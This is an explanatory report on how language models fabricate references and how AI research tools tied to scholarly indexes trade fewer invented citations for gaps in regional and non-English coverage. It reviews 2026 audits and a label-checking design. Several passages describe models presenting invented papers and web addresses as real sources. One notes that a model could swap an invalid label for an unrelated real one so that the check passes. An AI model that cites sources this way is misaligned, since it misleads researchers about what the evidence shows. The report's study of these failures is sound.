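# Fabricated references and coverage bias in AI research tools built on scholarly indexes

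## What is a curated scholarly index, and how do AI research tools use one?

AI research tools answer questions about the scholarly literature in prose, with references. Many of them search a scholarly index, a database of records describing papers, books and other academic works, and then have a language model write an answer from the records they find. Language models that write references from memory sometimes cite works that do not exist, and restricting a tool to an index should prevent this. But the tool then cannot cite anything missing from its index, and indexes cover some languages, regions and disciplines far more completely than others.

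Suppose a health researcher in Colombia wants studies on whether household water tanks raise the risk of dengue in one coastal city. She first asks a language model without a search function. One of the references it gives has a plausible title and authors and names a real journal, but the paper does not exist. She then asks a tool that searches Scopus, an index that the publisher Elsevier sells to universities by subscription. Every paper it lists exists. But the only survey of her city was published in Spanish in a local university's journal that Scopus does not index, and nothing in the answer shows that a study is missing.

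The researcher is fictional, but omissions like this one are easy to find. *The 'Big Three' of Scientific Information* (Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado, 2026) cites earlier research on the more than 25,000 journals that use a publishing platform called Open Journal Systems. About 80% of these journals are in the Global South, and Scopus indexes only 5.7% of the total.

### What an index holds and how works get in

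A curated scholarly index is a maintained database of records describing scholarly works, with rules about what it admits. The records usually do not include the works themselves. Anthropic's *Consensus*, a directory entry for the search tool of that name, lists the typical contents of a record: authors, journal, year, citation count, abstract and, where one exists, the DOI, a permanent code that a publisher registers for a work. Some indexes also keep records of people. Ai2, the non-profit institute that runs the index Semantic Scholar, stores authors' affiliations and, where it knows them, their ORCID numbers, which help distinguish researchers who share a name. Full text is much scarcer than abstracts. Ai2's research tool, Asta, searches the institute's 100 million abstracts but only 12.4 million full papers.

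Selective indexes admit journals after editorial review. For the Web of Science Core Collection, editors at Clarivate judge each journal against 28 criteria, 24 on editorial quality and four on citation impact. According to Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado, the collection contains 22,704 journals and 97 million records. It has become easier to enter through a second tier, the Emerging Sources Citation Index, which holds 9,504 of those journals and is for titles that do not yet reach the impact threshold. Clarivate can also remove journals, and it expelled more than 50 in 2023.

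Scopus is about the same size, having passed 100 million records in March 2025, with 28,791 active journals. An independent board of academics decides which journals to include. It receives about 3,500 applications a year. Roughly a third meet the minimum standards and about half of those are accepted, so around one applicant in six succeeds. The minimum standards include peer review, an abstract in English, and references in the Roman alphabet. The last two requirements mean extra work on every article for a journal in Arabic or Chinese, but not for one in English.

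Inclusive indexes take in most works they can identify from registries and the web. OpenAlex, which the non-profit OurResearch launched in 2022, is the largest open one. It harvests records from Crossref (a registry where publishers deposit DOIs), PubMed, preprint servers and university repositories, without filtering them first. It had about 260 million records at the end of 2024 and was adding some 50,000 a day. It includes articles, books, datasets and dissertations in any language. OurResearch takes this approach because, in its view, editorial selection excludes regional research, work in languages other than English and fields with different review customs from the natural sciences.

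An inclusive index can also admit predatory journals, which charge authors while doing little or no real review. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado cite a test by Donner (2025), which found that OpenAlex contained 36.5% of 400 journals taken from a commercial list of predatory titles. A record in an inclusive index is therefore decent evidence that a work exists but weak evidence that anyone competent reviewed it.

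Semantic Scholar takes the same inclusive approach. AIwire (2025) reports that it has more than 200 million papers, while *Undermind.ai*, a journal's review of a tool that searches Semantic Scholar, gives 225 million. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index, covers only biomedicine and is much smaller, with over 36 million records according to Anthropic's *Using the PubMed connector in Claude*. Its core, MEDLINE, admits journals on the advice of an expert committee, but PubMed also lists articles that reach the library's full-text archive by other routes, such as deposits that research funders require.

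Google Scholar doesn't fit the definition of a curated index well, because its software crawls the web for documents that look scholarly and Google publishes no list of what it includes. OpenAlex's comparison table lists Google Scholar at 389 million works, the most of any source in the table, and classes its data as closed. Google has built its own tool on it, Google Scholar Labs, but outside developers have no official way to do the same.

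Reported sizes for an index also vary by source. Elicit, the maker of another research tool, gives 71 million records for Web of Science and 65 million for Scopus. These figures match a 2025 study by Culbert and colleagues but are well below the ones above. The same study found that 16.8 million publications from 2015 to 2022 with a DOI appear in all three of Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex. These shared publications make up 74% of the Web of Science records for the period, about 60% of the Scopus records and only about a fifth of OpenAlex's.

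### From a question to a cited answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system retrieves documents and a language model then writes from them. Bergianska's *AI-assisted Literature Search*, a guide that Stockholm University Library updated in May 2026, describes how research tools apply this method. The user types a question in ordinary language. The tool converts the question into a keyword search, or into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) that it compares with the vectors of papers in the index, or both. It ranks the results and sends the top ones, often just titles and abstracts, to the language model, along with the question and an instruction to rely on those documents alone. The model then writes a summary with references.

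An index-grounded tool is an AI research tool that retrieves records from a scholarly index, writes its answer from them, and cites them. An unaided model, by contrast, answers from its training alone. A web-search chatbot is a general-purpose language model that can search the open web before it answers, so its sources may include news articles and blog posts. It may also answer without searching. The boundary between web-search chatbots and index-grounded tools is blurring, because makers of index-grounded tools now offer connectors that let a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude search their indexes directly.

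The retrieval step varies more than the makers' descriptions suggest. Tay's *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines* compares three assistants that vendors have added to established library products. In the Web of Science Research Assistant, a language model writes a keyword query, and the top eight results match those of an ordinary Web of Science search for the same query. The Primo Research Assistant, part of a search system that many university libraries use, generates ten variants of the question, searches for them all and reorders the top 30 results by vector similarity. Scopus AI runs a keyword search and a vector search side by side and merges the two lists. In Tay's informal tests, repeating a question changed the generated query about one time in five in the first two tools and about half the time in Scopus AI, so a paper missing from one answer may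 appear in the next.

According to Elsevier (2026), in *Scopus AI-Enabled Features (Scopus AI, Semantic Search, AI Query Builder)*, a first summary in Scopus AI cites no more than 20 papers, and the longer reports draw on no more than 40. The tool selects them partly by relevance, recency and citation count. A seldom-cited paper can therefore be in Scopus and match the question well, but still be left out in favour of better-known work.

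The newer companies mostly rely on the open indexes. Elicit and Consensus name the same three suppliers, but Elicit counts 138 million papers and Consensus more than 400 million. Elicit removes overlapping and incomplete records and excludes books and dissertations, while Consensus adds results from its own web crawl, as Bentley University's *What is Consensus AI* explains. Such totals are a poor guide to which tool reaches more of the literature. Undermind advertises a search over more than 200 million papers without naming the index on the same page, but the journal review identifies it as Semantic Scholar. Asta also uses Semantic Scholar, according to *Asta*, an entry in the research tools guide from ZBW, a German economics library.

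| Tool | Index behind it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scopus AI | Scopus; summaries use abstracts of works published since 2003 | Elsevier |
| Web of Science Research Assistant | Web of Science | Bergianska |
| Primo Research Assistant | Central Discovery Index, minus content whose owners have opted out | Tay |
| Elicit | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed | Elicit |
| Consensus | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed, plus its own crawl | Anthropic; Bentley University |
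| Undermind | Semantic Scholar | *Undermind.ai* |
| Asta | Semantic Scholar | ZBW |

Scite, another widely used tool, has its own index, built around the sentences in which one paper cites another. Tay notes that Scite's assistant also uses a language model to write the search strategy.

Four of the seven tools in the table depend on Semantic Scholar in whole or in part, so a gap in that index can show up in several products that look independent of one another. The Bergianska guide makes a similar point about open indexes in general and mentions books and the humanities as areas of weak coverage.

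### When a citation goes wrong

"Hallucinated citation" is a loose phrase that covers several different faults, and an index helps with some of them much more than others.

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist, such as the dengue paper. An existence check, which looks the work up in indexes or registries, should expose the fabrication.

A metadata error is a wrong detail, such as the year or an author, in a reference to a real work. Leiden University's *AI in Academic Databases*, a library guide from October 2026, reports that the research assistant in the ProQuest databases sometimes mistakes a book chapter's title for its author's name. The problem can also come from the index itself, since a tool can copy its record perfectly and still give a year that another index contradicts. OpenAlex tends to record the year a paper first appeared online, while Web of Science tends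 to record the year of the journal issue. Mongeon and colleagues, whose results Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado report, matched publications from 2021 to 2023 across the two indexes and found different years for 8.1% of them.

An unsupported citation is a reference to a real work that does not back the claim it accompanies. An advertisement on Undermind's website gives an example in which two AI agents are contrasted. A researcher asks whether the literature supports a planned study of brain stimulation and working memory. One agent reads the abstract of a 2014 review, finds a pooled effect of 0.25 and answers yes. But that figure combines accuracy with reaction time, and the researcher's question is about accuracy, where the effect is about 0.09. Checking that the reference exists would not catch the error, because the review is real and every detail of the reference could be correct.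 Tools that work mainly from abstracts can make this error however good their index is.

### Measuring what a tool misses

Coverage is the share of a defined body of literature that an index contains. Elicit quotes a 2025 study by Rajit and colleagues that searched several indexes for 1,249 papers from international clinical guidelines. OpenAlex had 98.6% of them and PubMed had 93.0%, so OpenAlex was missing about 18 papers and PubMed about 87. Both percentages are high, but they apply to papers that guideline authors had already found and thought worth citing. They are very little evidence of how well either index covers a Colombian university journal. Coverage bias is a systematic difference in coverage between kinds of literature, for example by language or region, and it can't be detected in a sample that contains only one kind.

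Recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of all relevant works that a search finds. Precision is the share of the works it returns that are relevant. Raising one often lowers the other. For *Putting Web of Science Research Assistant to the test*, Libmann asked the tool in 2024 about computer vision systems for defect detection. It returned 58,039 results, apparently because it included papers on either concept instead of requiring both. A list that long may have high recall, but most of the results will be irrelevant.

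For an index-grounded tool, coverage sets a ceiling on recall. If 100 relevant works exist, the index holds 80 and the search finds 40 of those, recall is 40%. Of the 60 missed works, 20 were not in the index and 40 were in it but the search didn't find them. Libmann's test also includes a small search failure. A question about "CO2 capture in the atmosphere" returned papers on capturing carbon dioxide at factories, even though the index held the right papers. When the question used "direct air capture of CO2" instead, the first eight results were relevant.

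Recall scores also depend on how many results a tool returns. Elicit measured how many expert-chosen biomedical papers different search engines found. It requested up to 200 results from each, but Consensus returned at most 20.

One hypothesis is that the more tightly a tool's maker ties its citations to an index, the fewer references the tool fabricates and the more real, relevant work it leaves out. For this trade-off to be real, tying citations to an index has to reduce fabrication by a useful amount, the index's gaps have to change what users end up reading, and it must be impossible to get the first effect without the second. The last condition looks the most doubtful, because a developer doesn't have to use the same index to find works and to check that they exist. A tool could search widely, on the open web or in regional databases, and then check every registry it can reach to confirm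 that the works exist. A wider search also doesn't guarantee a fuller answer. In a benchmark that Undermind ran on its own product, with 23 research goals and ten minutes of searching, its index-based search found 73% of the relevant papers on average, while general-purpose models searching the open web found between 29% and 39%.

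## How often do language models invent references without an index?

Tying a tool to an index is only worthwhile if the two main alternatives, unaided models and web-search chatbots, invent references often enough to matter. Researchers have mostly counted invented papers when testing unaided models and invented web addresses when testing chatbots that search, so the two sets of rates can't be compared directly.

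### Unaided models

The most recent large test, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), includes models released up to May 2026. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked the models, without web access, to supply it in full, with a DOI or PubMed number. They counted a reference as fabricated if a search for its title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar found no matching work.

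Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% contained a fabricated reference. This average has limited use because the 26 models include old and very small ones that few people would now choose for this job. Individual models' rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) to 98.4% for Ministral 3B (December 2025), a small model from Mistral. The other four models released in 2026 also differed widely, with rates of 14.5% for GPT-5.5, 18.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 40.2% for Grok 4.3 and 71.4% for Mistral Small.

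Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest fabrication rate largely because it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of cases. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated, a higher share than for GPT-5.5, which almost never declined. A refusal is much better for the user than a fake reference, so it's not obvious which model did better overall.

OpenAI's models have improved unevenly. The share of references they fabricated fell from 61.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) to 35.9% for GPT-4o (May 2024), then barely changed through GPT-5.2 (December 2025), at 36.4%. GPT-5.5, released four months later, had well under half that rate. Some of the gain may come from more recent training data, as Topaz and colleagues point out. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 suggested 20 references for each of 1,000 papers,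 and more of them were verifiable when the model reasoned for longer. None of these tests includes a model released after May 2026, so the best current models may well do better.

Metadata errors were common even when the paper was real. Topaz and colleagues found that only 51.7% of references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it had a correct author list. When the list was wrong, the model had usually got the first author right and made up the rest. In one case, a model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. No model got every field right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

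The task was hard because the model had to fill a specific gap. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was itself a fabrication that had appeared in the published literature, so there may be no real paper that fits some of those passages. A request for "some papers on dengue" gives the model much more room to choose a paper it can cite correctly.

Two other tests from 2026 used requests closer to that. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gave ten models about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. Each prompt asked for either the most influential papers on a topic or recent advances, and told the model to list at least eight papers and cite only those it was confident existed. Software compared each of the 69,557 references with Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored the best match out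 of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. Naser counted references scoring below 80 as hallucinated. The rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Many of those "hallucinated" references are probably real. A reference to a real paper that has the wrong year and a few wrong authors can easily score below 80. An automated web check of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 found that 71 existed. With a threshold of 65, the range falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%, which is closer to the rate of fabrication without metadata errors.

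The rates may also be too low. Some of Naser's prompts supplied a list of real papers and asked the model to pick five, and the totals seem to include the answers. For requests that relied on memory, Naser reports fabrication rates of 55.0% for influential papers and 74.1% for recent ones at the strict threshold, compared with 41.7% for all the references together. This probably offsets at least some of the overstatement in the headline range, but it's hard to say which effect is larger.

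Naser also concludes that models invent references only when someone asks for them, since none of the 3,030 control responses contained a citation. But the control prompt told the models not to cite anything, so this result was almost guaranteed.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, nearly all from 2025, in 40 fields of computer science. They named an example paper in the prompt, required exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references, and forbade an empty answer. They then used software to search for each title in DBLP (a computer science bibliography), Google Scholar and then the open web. About half of the 331,809 references had no match. The unmatched share ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The team checked 400 unmatched references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

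The 14% to 95% range combines runs with a search option on and runs with it off. With search off, the range is nearly the same, at 14.7% to 95.3%. The option made little difference for most models, though it apparently raised GPT-5's fabrication rate from 42.5% to 59.0%. Xu and colleagues turned it on through a third-party service that may not have activated the developers' own search tools, so these results are weak evidence about real web-search chatbots.

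Six models appear in more than one of the three tests, so their results can show how much the choice of test matters. All figures are percentages of references, except those from Topaz and colleagues, which are percentages of responses.

| Model and release date | Naser, strict match | Naser, lenient match | Xu and colleagues, search off | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025) | 28.9 | 14.0 | 14.7 | 43.9 |
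| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 33.5 | 11.8 | 44.2 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | – | – | 59.7 | 50.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | 49.4 | 18.0 | – | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 45.3 | 16.7 | – | 83.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 56.8 | 22.8 | – | 32.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has a fabrication rate of 14% or 44%, depending on the task. The models' ranking also varies between tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-4o-mini in Naser's test but far better in the test by Topaz and colleagues, partly because it could decline there and did so 14.9% of the time.

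### Why the rates vary so much

Larger models generally give more verifiable references. Topaz and colleagues found that the smallest model gave the fewest for every developer that supplied several sizes. Naser saw the same pattern in two model families.

The familiarity of the topic matters at least as much. A model is more likely to have learned a paper's details if its training data mentions the paper often. In the test by Xu and colleagues, models invented an average of 28.8% of their references in computational linguistics and 80.2% in digital libraries. Naser cites an earlier experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders such as body dysmorphic disorder.

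Results from repeated prompts also support this explanation. When a model gave a reference in only one of three runs of the same prompt, Naser could match it to a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% when the reference came up in two or three runs. Models seem to recall papers from their training data fairly consistently, but to invent different references each time when they have none to recall.

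An unaided model therefore has a coverage bias too. The confirmed references in Naser's audit had median citation counts between about 360 and 1,130, depending on the model, while a typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100. Between 77% and 92% were open access, compared with a little over half of the literature. A household survey in a Colombian university journal is unlikely to appear in such a list. Index-grounded tools and unaided models are both selective, but the unaided model's selection is probably narrower.

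Language models have particular trouble citing recent papers. Xu and colleagues could not trace 27.6% of the references dated 2000 and 98.8% of those dated 2025. Most of the models had finished training before or during 2025, so they could have known very few papers from that year. Some of the increase may also come from models putting recent dates on papers they make up. Naser's audit varied the request, and all ten models did worse when asked for recent work than when asked for influential work, by between 12 and 24 percentage points.

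Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference in the rate of invented references between requests for 10, 20 and 30, although a model asked for more papers than it knows would have to invent the rest. This doesn't rule out an effect for a single reference or for a hundred. Having to meet a quota may also matter more than its size, but the study couldn't test this because all of its prompts set one. The two GPT-5 models in Naser's audit gave far fewer references than the others and had the lowest rates at the strict threshold. This is consistent with a model doing better when it can stop early, but doesn't prove it.

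### Chatbots that search the web

Web search should help, because the chatbot can cite a page it has just found. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked how often the web addresses in such answers are real. They analysed answers to 100 research questions from eight web-search chatbots and two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They counted an address as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it.

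By this measure, the share of invented addresses across ten systems ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 5.4% for GPT-4.1 and 8.8% for the search version of GPT-4o. All ten models are from 2024 and 2025.

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of the addresses they gave, against 4.8% for the chatbots. That comparison depends almost entirely on Gemini's agent, which gave more than 100 addresses per question and supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' total. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight chatbots. This may be because it cites only pages it has opened, but the researchers could not test that explanation.

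The dead addresses also suggest which systems relied on their search results. About two-thirds of those from OpenAI's agent had once led to real pages, which is consistent with a slightly out-of-date search index. The archive had no record of any of the dead addresses from four OpenAI chatbots, including GPT-4.1. Those models were probably writing some addresses from memory even though they could search.

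In a second set of questions, which covered 32 fields, Rao and colleagues collected 168,021 web addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. About 8.2% failed to load, with rates ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. These figures include pages that once existed, so they are not comparable with the 3% to 13% range.

An invented web address also differs from an invented paper. A chatbot can describe a real paper correctly but give the wrong address, and the reader can still find the paper by title. It can also attach a working address to a paper that doesn't exist. Many of the addresses have nothing to do with papers. For example, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations went to the discussion site Reddit. Rao and colleagues did not measure invented bibliographic entries, so their results don't include a fabrication rate in the sense used for unaided models.

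Their measure can overcount or undercount invented addresses. A real page counts as invented if it disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it. But the researchers left out addresses that blocked their software, and an invented address counts as real if it happens to load, for example by redirecting to a homepage. They describe their rates as lower bounds, but it isn't clear that the measure undercounts more than it overcounts.

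In *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval*, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista (2025) posed as a student and asked the free versions of eight chatbots for ten academic references for a final degree project. They made the request in February 2025, once in each of five subjects, including cardiology and art history. Of the 400 references, 26.5% were fully correct and 33.8% were partly correct. The remaining 39.8% includes both wrong and fabricated references, so it is not a fabrication rate.

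Copilot (running GPT-4), Perplexity (Sonar) and Claude (3.5 Sonnet) invented the most references. Perplexity did so even though web search is its main feature. Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 invented none, but each gave only 50 references, so its true rate could still be about 6%. The task was also easy, because well-known textbooks can satisfy a request for "relevant" references on a whole discipline. The chatbots favoured books, which they fabricated much less often than journal articles. The journal version of the study came out in 2026, but the results describe free products from early 2025.

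There is some evidence that newer products do much better. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), ChatGPT Pro 5.5 produced a list of about 40 references for a physics literature review with no errors. It was tested on only one project, while the older systems in the study were tested on eight. Only four of the papers it listed were also on the human expert's list, so an error-free list may still be quite different from the one a specialist would choose.

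### What reaches print

Published papers show how many invented references get past authors, reviewers and editors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They found 95.1% of the titles by searching Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They then used a language model to remove non-academic items and repair garbled titles, which left 1.54% of references without a match. They looked for those on Google Scholar.

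Some of the remaining references were real but had formatting problems or cited works that the large databases don't index. Papers contained references like these long before ChatGPT, and their share was roughly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat this earlier share as the normal error rate and attribute only the increase since then to language models. If, hypothetically, 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.3% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.3% of the references in 2025 were fabricated, but they couldn't identify which ones.

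This method avoids blaming a language model for every obscure but real source. It does assume that the normal error rate would have stayed the same, which can't be checked directly. Data from Xu and colleagues make the assumption look reasonable, at least for computer science. They examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, with a manual check of every suspicious reference. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, and then rose to 1.61% in 2025. (Their count includes real papers with badly wrong titles. One such title appeared in 16 different papers, apparently because a website's citation button supplied it.)

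By August 2025, the estimated share of fabricated references was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science and law. The data end in August, but if the trend continued through December, the four collections would have gained around 150,000 fabricated references in 2025. The fabricated references were spread over many papers and usually made up less than a tenth of a paper's reference list.

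In an audit that The Lancet published in May 2026, Topaz's group found far fewer fabricated references than Zhao and colleagues estimated. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 works out at about one in 370. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers in the audit with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and then to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

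The gap between the two audits is probably mostly because the Lancet audit only considered references with a PubMed identifier. The audits also cover different periods, but that can't explain most of the gap. The Lancet audit's software retrieved the record behind each identifier and compared it with the reference in the paper, so it couldn't count invented references that had no identifier. The audit also didn't estimate how many fabrications it missed, as Practical Neurology notes, although it found that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated. One in 277 is therefore probably a minimum.

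Neither audit can prove that language models caused the rise. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, may account for some of it. The timing is consistent with language models being a cause, since both audits found the sharpest growth from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues also found higher rates of fabricated references in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing.

These rates are far below the laboratory rates, mainly because the denominators differ. Laboratory tests measure the share of fakes among references that a model wrote, while the published rates cover all references, most of which authors probably still find by searching or by reading other papers. Authors also catch some of the fakes before they submit, which is why Zhao and colleagues regard laboratory rates as an upper bound on what happens in practice. Suppose that a tenth of the references in new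 papers came from models that invented 15% of them, and that authors removed four out of five of the fakes. The published rate would then be 0.3%, close to the estimates for arXiv and PubMed Central. Nobody knows the real values, but the example shows that a high laboratory rate is compatible with a low published rate.

Checks after submission seem to make less difference. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, and that 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints remain when a journal publishes the paper. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. Publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the Lancet audit, according to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works.

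Fabricated references left in published papers can make later fakes harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that match no real publication and are listed only because other papers cite them. A check that accepts such a listing as proof that a paper exists will miss the fabrication.

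## How does tying citations to an index prevent invention?

In a well-designed tool, ordinary software around the language model prevents false references by never letting the model write references itself. Restricting the tool to an index isn't enough by itself, because the model can still write a false reference even when instructed to cite only the papers it was given.

### Labels in place of references

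Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, sets out one such design in four steps:

1. The database gives every document, or piece of a document, a unique identifier. Search results carry these identifiers along with their text.
2. The model writes the answer and puts only an identifier after each claim, with no author, title or year.
3. A script compares each identifier in the draft with those of the documents that the search returned.
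4. The script replaces each valid identifier with a full reference, which it copies from the stored record.

Suppose the researcher who asked about water tanks and dengue uses a tool of this kind, and it retrieves three records (all fictional):

| Label | Record |
|---|---|
| R1 | A 2018 survey of how households store water in northern Colombia |
| R2 | A 2021 trial of tank covers and mosquito larvae |
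| R3 | A 2015 study of dengue in Caribbean port cities |

The model drafts two sentences: "Covering household tanks reduced the number of mosquito larvae (R2). Homes with uncovered tanks also had more cases of dengue (R7)." The script finds R2 among the retrieved labels but not R7, so it rejects the draft. In a version of the design that Tay describes in a later article, the software then prompts the model to try again. Once every label is valid, the script replaces R2 with the authors, title, journal and year from that paper's record. The researcher never sees R7, and the model has no opportunity to make up a title for it.

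The second sentence may not get any better, though. The model could keep the claim and replace the invented R7 with R1, which would pass the check even if the survey never counted dengue cases and so didn't support the claim. If the software deleted R7, the claim would stay in the answer without a source.

If the script works properly, every reference it prints matches a record that the search retrieved, however unreliable the model is. This guarantee is useful only if the record describes a real work, which the script can't check. The guarantee also covers only labels, so if the model writes that "a 2016 survey in Cartagena found the same" without a label, the script has nothing to compare.

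The script also has to check labels against the retrieved records, not the whole index. If a tool used DOIs as labels and accepted any DOI in the index, the model could cite a real paper that appeared in its training data but not in the search results. The reference would be genuine, but the model would have written the claim without any of the paper's text in its input.

### Weaker designs

The simplest form of retrieval-augmented generation relies entirely on instructing the model to use the retrieved documents. This may work most of the time, but nothing detects when it fails, and Tay thinks no prompt can make a model completely reliable.

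Other tools could let the model write out the reference from the record. This is safer than relying on the model's memory, but the model can still change a detail or fill in an author missing from the record. A script could compare the written reference with the record, but it would need a rule for how much difference to allow. A label needs no such rule because it either matches or doesn't.

Tay argues that web-search chatbots can't easily use the label design because they don't search a known, bounded collection. A developer could still label the pages that a chatbot opens and check its links in the same way, but this would guarantee only that the cited pages are real. A page that mentions a paper is much weaker evidence that the paper exists than a publisher's record of it.

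### What the makers disclose

The makers of index-grounded tools say more about the result than about how they achieve it. McGill University quotes the Consensus website: "Every paper we cite is guaranteed to be real." TMC Library reproduces a longer statement, which distinguishes between fake sources, wrong facts from the model's memory, and real sources that the model misreads. According to the statement, only misreading is possible in Consensus, because the tool searches a research database for every question.

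Searching first doesn't rule out the other two errors. A label check would deal with fake sources, but the model could still add an unlabelled sentence from memory, so Consensus would need another safeguard for the claim about wrong facts to hold.

Tay thinks that something like the label design underlies Undermind, Consensus and Scite, but notes that the details differ and that the makers don't always publish them. Elicit makes much the same promise as Consensus, at least implicitly. The low rates of fabrication in tests suggest that these tools do have an effective check, though for most of them this is an inference from their output. The two big open indexes are better documented, since both Ai2 and OpenAlex have published fairly detailed accounts of how they build their records.

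Newer features make the promises harder to assess. In Tay's *From Fixed Search Workflows to Agentic Academic Search*, Elicit's Research Agents had to find papers that a particular article could have cited but didn't. They usually succeeded if the prompt told them to search the web, because Elicit's academic search couldn't supply the article's reference list. Such an agent's answer may therefore mix index records with material from web pages. Users know almost nothing about how a vendor has set up its agents, so they can't easily tell whether both kinds of source go through the same check.

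### Errors the check lets through

Metadata errors in the index pass into the answer. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how Semantic Scholar combines more than 50 sources, including publishers, preprint servers and its own web crawler. Software also extracts details from PDFs, which store the position of characters on a page but don't mark which ones form the title. Another program then decides whether two records with similar titles describe the same paper, and all of these steps can introduce errors.

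*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives two examples of errors in Semantic Scholar's records. One record dropped the last three words of the title "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural language generation tasks". Another, for an OpenAI paper on safe exploration, left out the first author, Alex Ray. Published papers repeat both mistakes, and a tool with the label design would too.

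OpenAlex can also list one paper as two. According to *Repositories*, its help page for people who run online archives, OpenAlex treats a copy of a published paper as a different work if the archive gives the copy its own DOI and doesn't also supply the publisher's. A tool could then cite the same study twice, and a reader might take the two references for independent evidence.

Retracted papers are real works, so they pass as well. The research tool SciSpace tells developers who use its data that it flags retracted papers but keeps them so that citations to them still resolve. It says the flag can take up to seven days to reflect a retraction, and advises developers to filter these papers out of anything users see. Code can filter them out fairly easily, as long as the index has the flag and the tool reads it. Journal quality ratings are a poor substitute. Tay (2025), in *A 2025 Deep Dive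 of Consensus*, points out that even the journals Consensus labels most rigorous publish weak studies and ones that are later retracted.

Retraction flags don't help until a work is retracted. Tay mentions a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. Before the retraction, an index-grounded tool could have cited the book correctly and still passed on claims that rested on invented sources.

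Unsupported citations pass the label check too. Extra software can catch some cases where a model labels a sentence R1 but took the information from R2. Sentences that cite the right paper but overstate its finding are much harder to detect.

### How an invented paper gets a Google Scholar record

The Google Scholar listings that Zhao and colleagues found for invented works are a by-product of how Google counts citations. Its software reads the bibliography of each paper and tries to match every entry to a document it already has. When it can't find a match, it may create a record from the entry alone and mark it [CITATION]. The record has no abstract and usually no link to the text, and it repeats any mistakes in the bibliography. It does have a citation count, which rises as more papers cite the work. Tay suspects that Google Scholar requires more than one citing paper before it creates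 a record.

The practice is sensible because many real works are only in print or behind barriers that Google's software can't get past. Tay's blog posts have [CITATION] records because scholars have cited them. But the software can't distinguish a work it failed to find from one that doesn't exist.

The education researcher Ben Williamson found a paper of this kind cited in a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. It was called "Education governance and datafication" and was attributed to him, but he had never written it. Williamson (2026), *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, describes a Google search that turned up the same title with a co-author added and a different journal. Tay found that what appears to be the same invented paper had 43 citations on Google Scholar.

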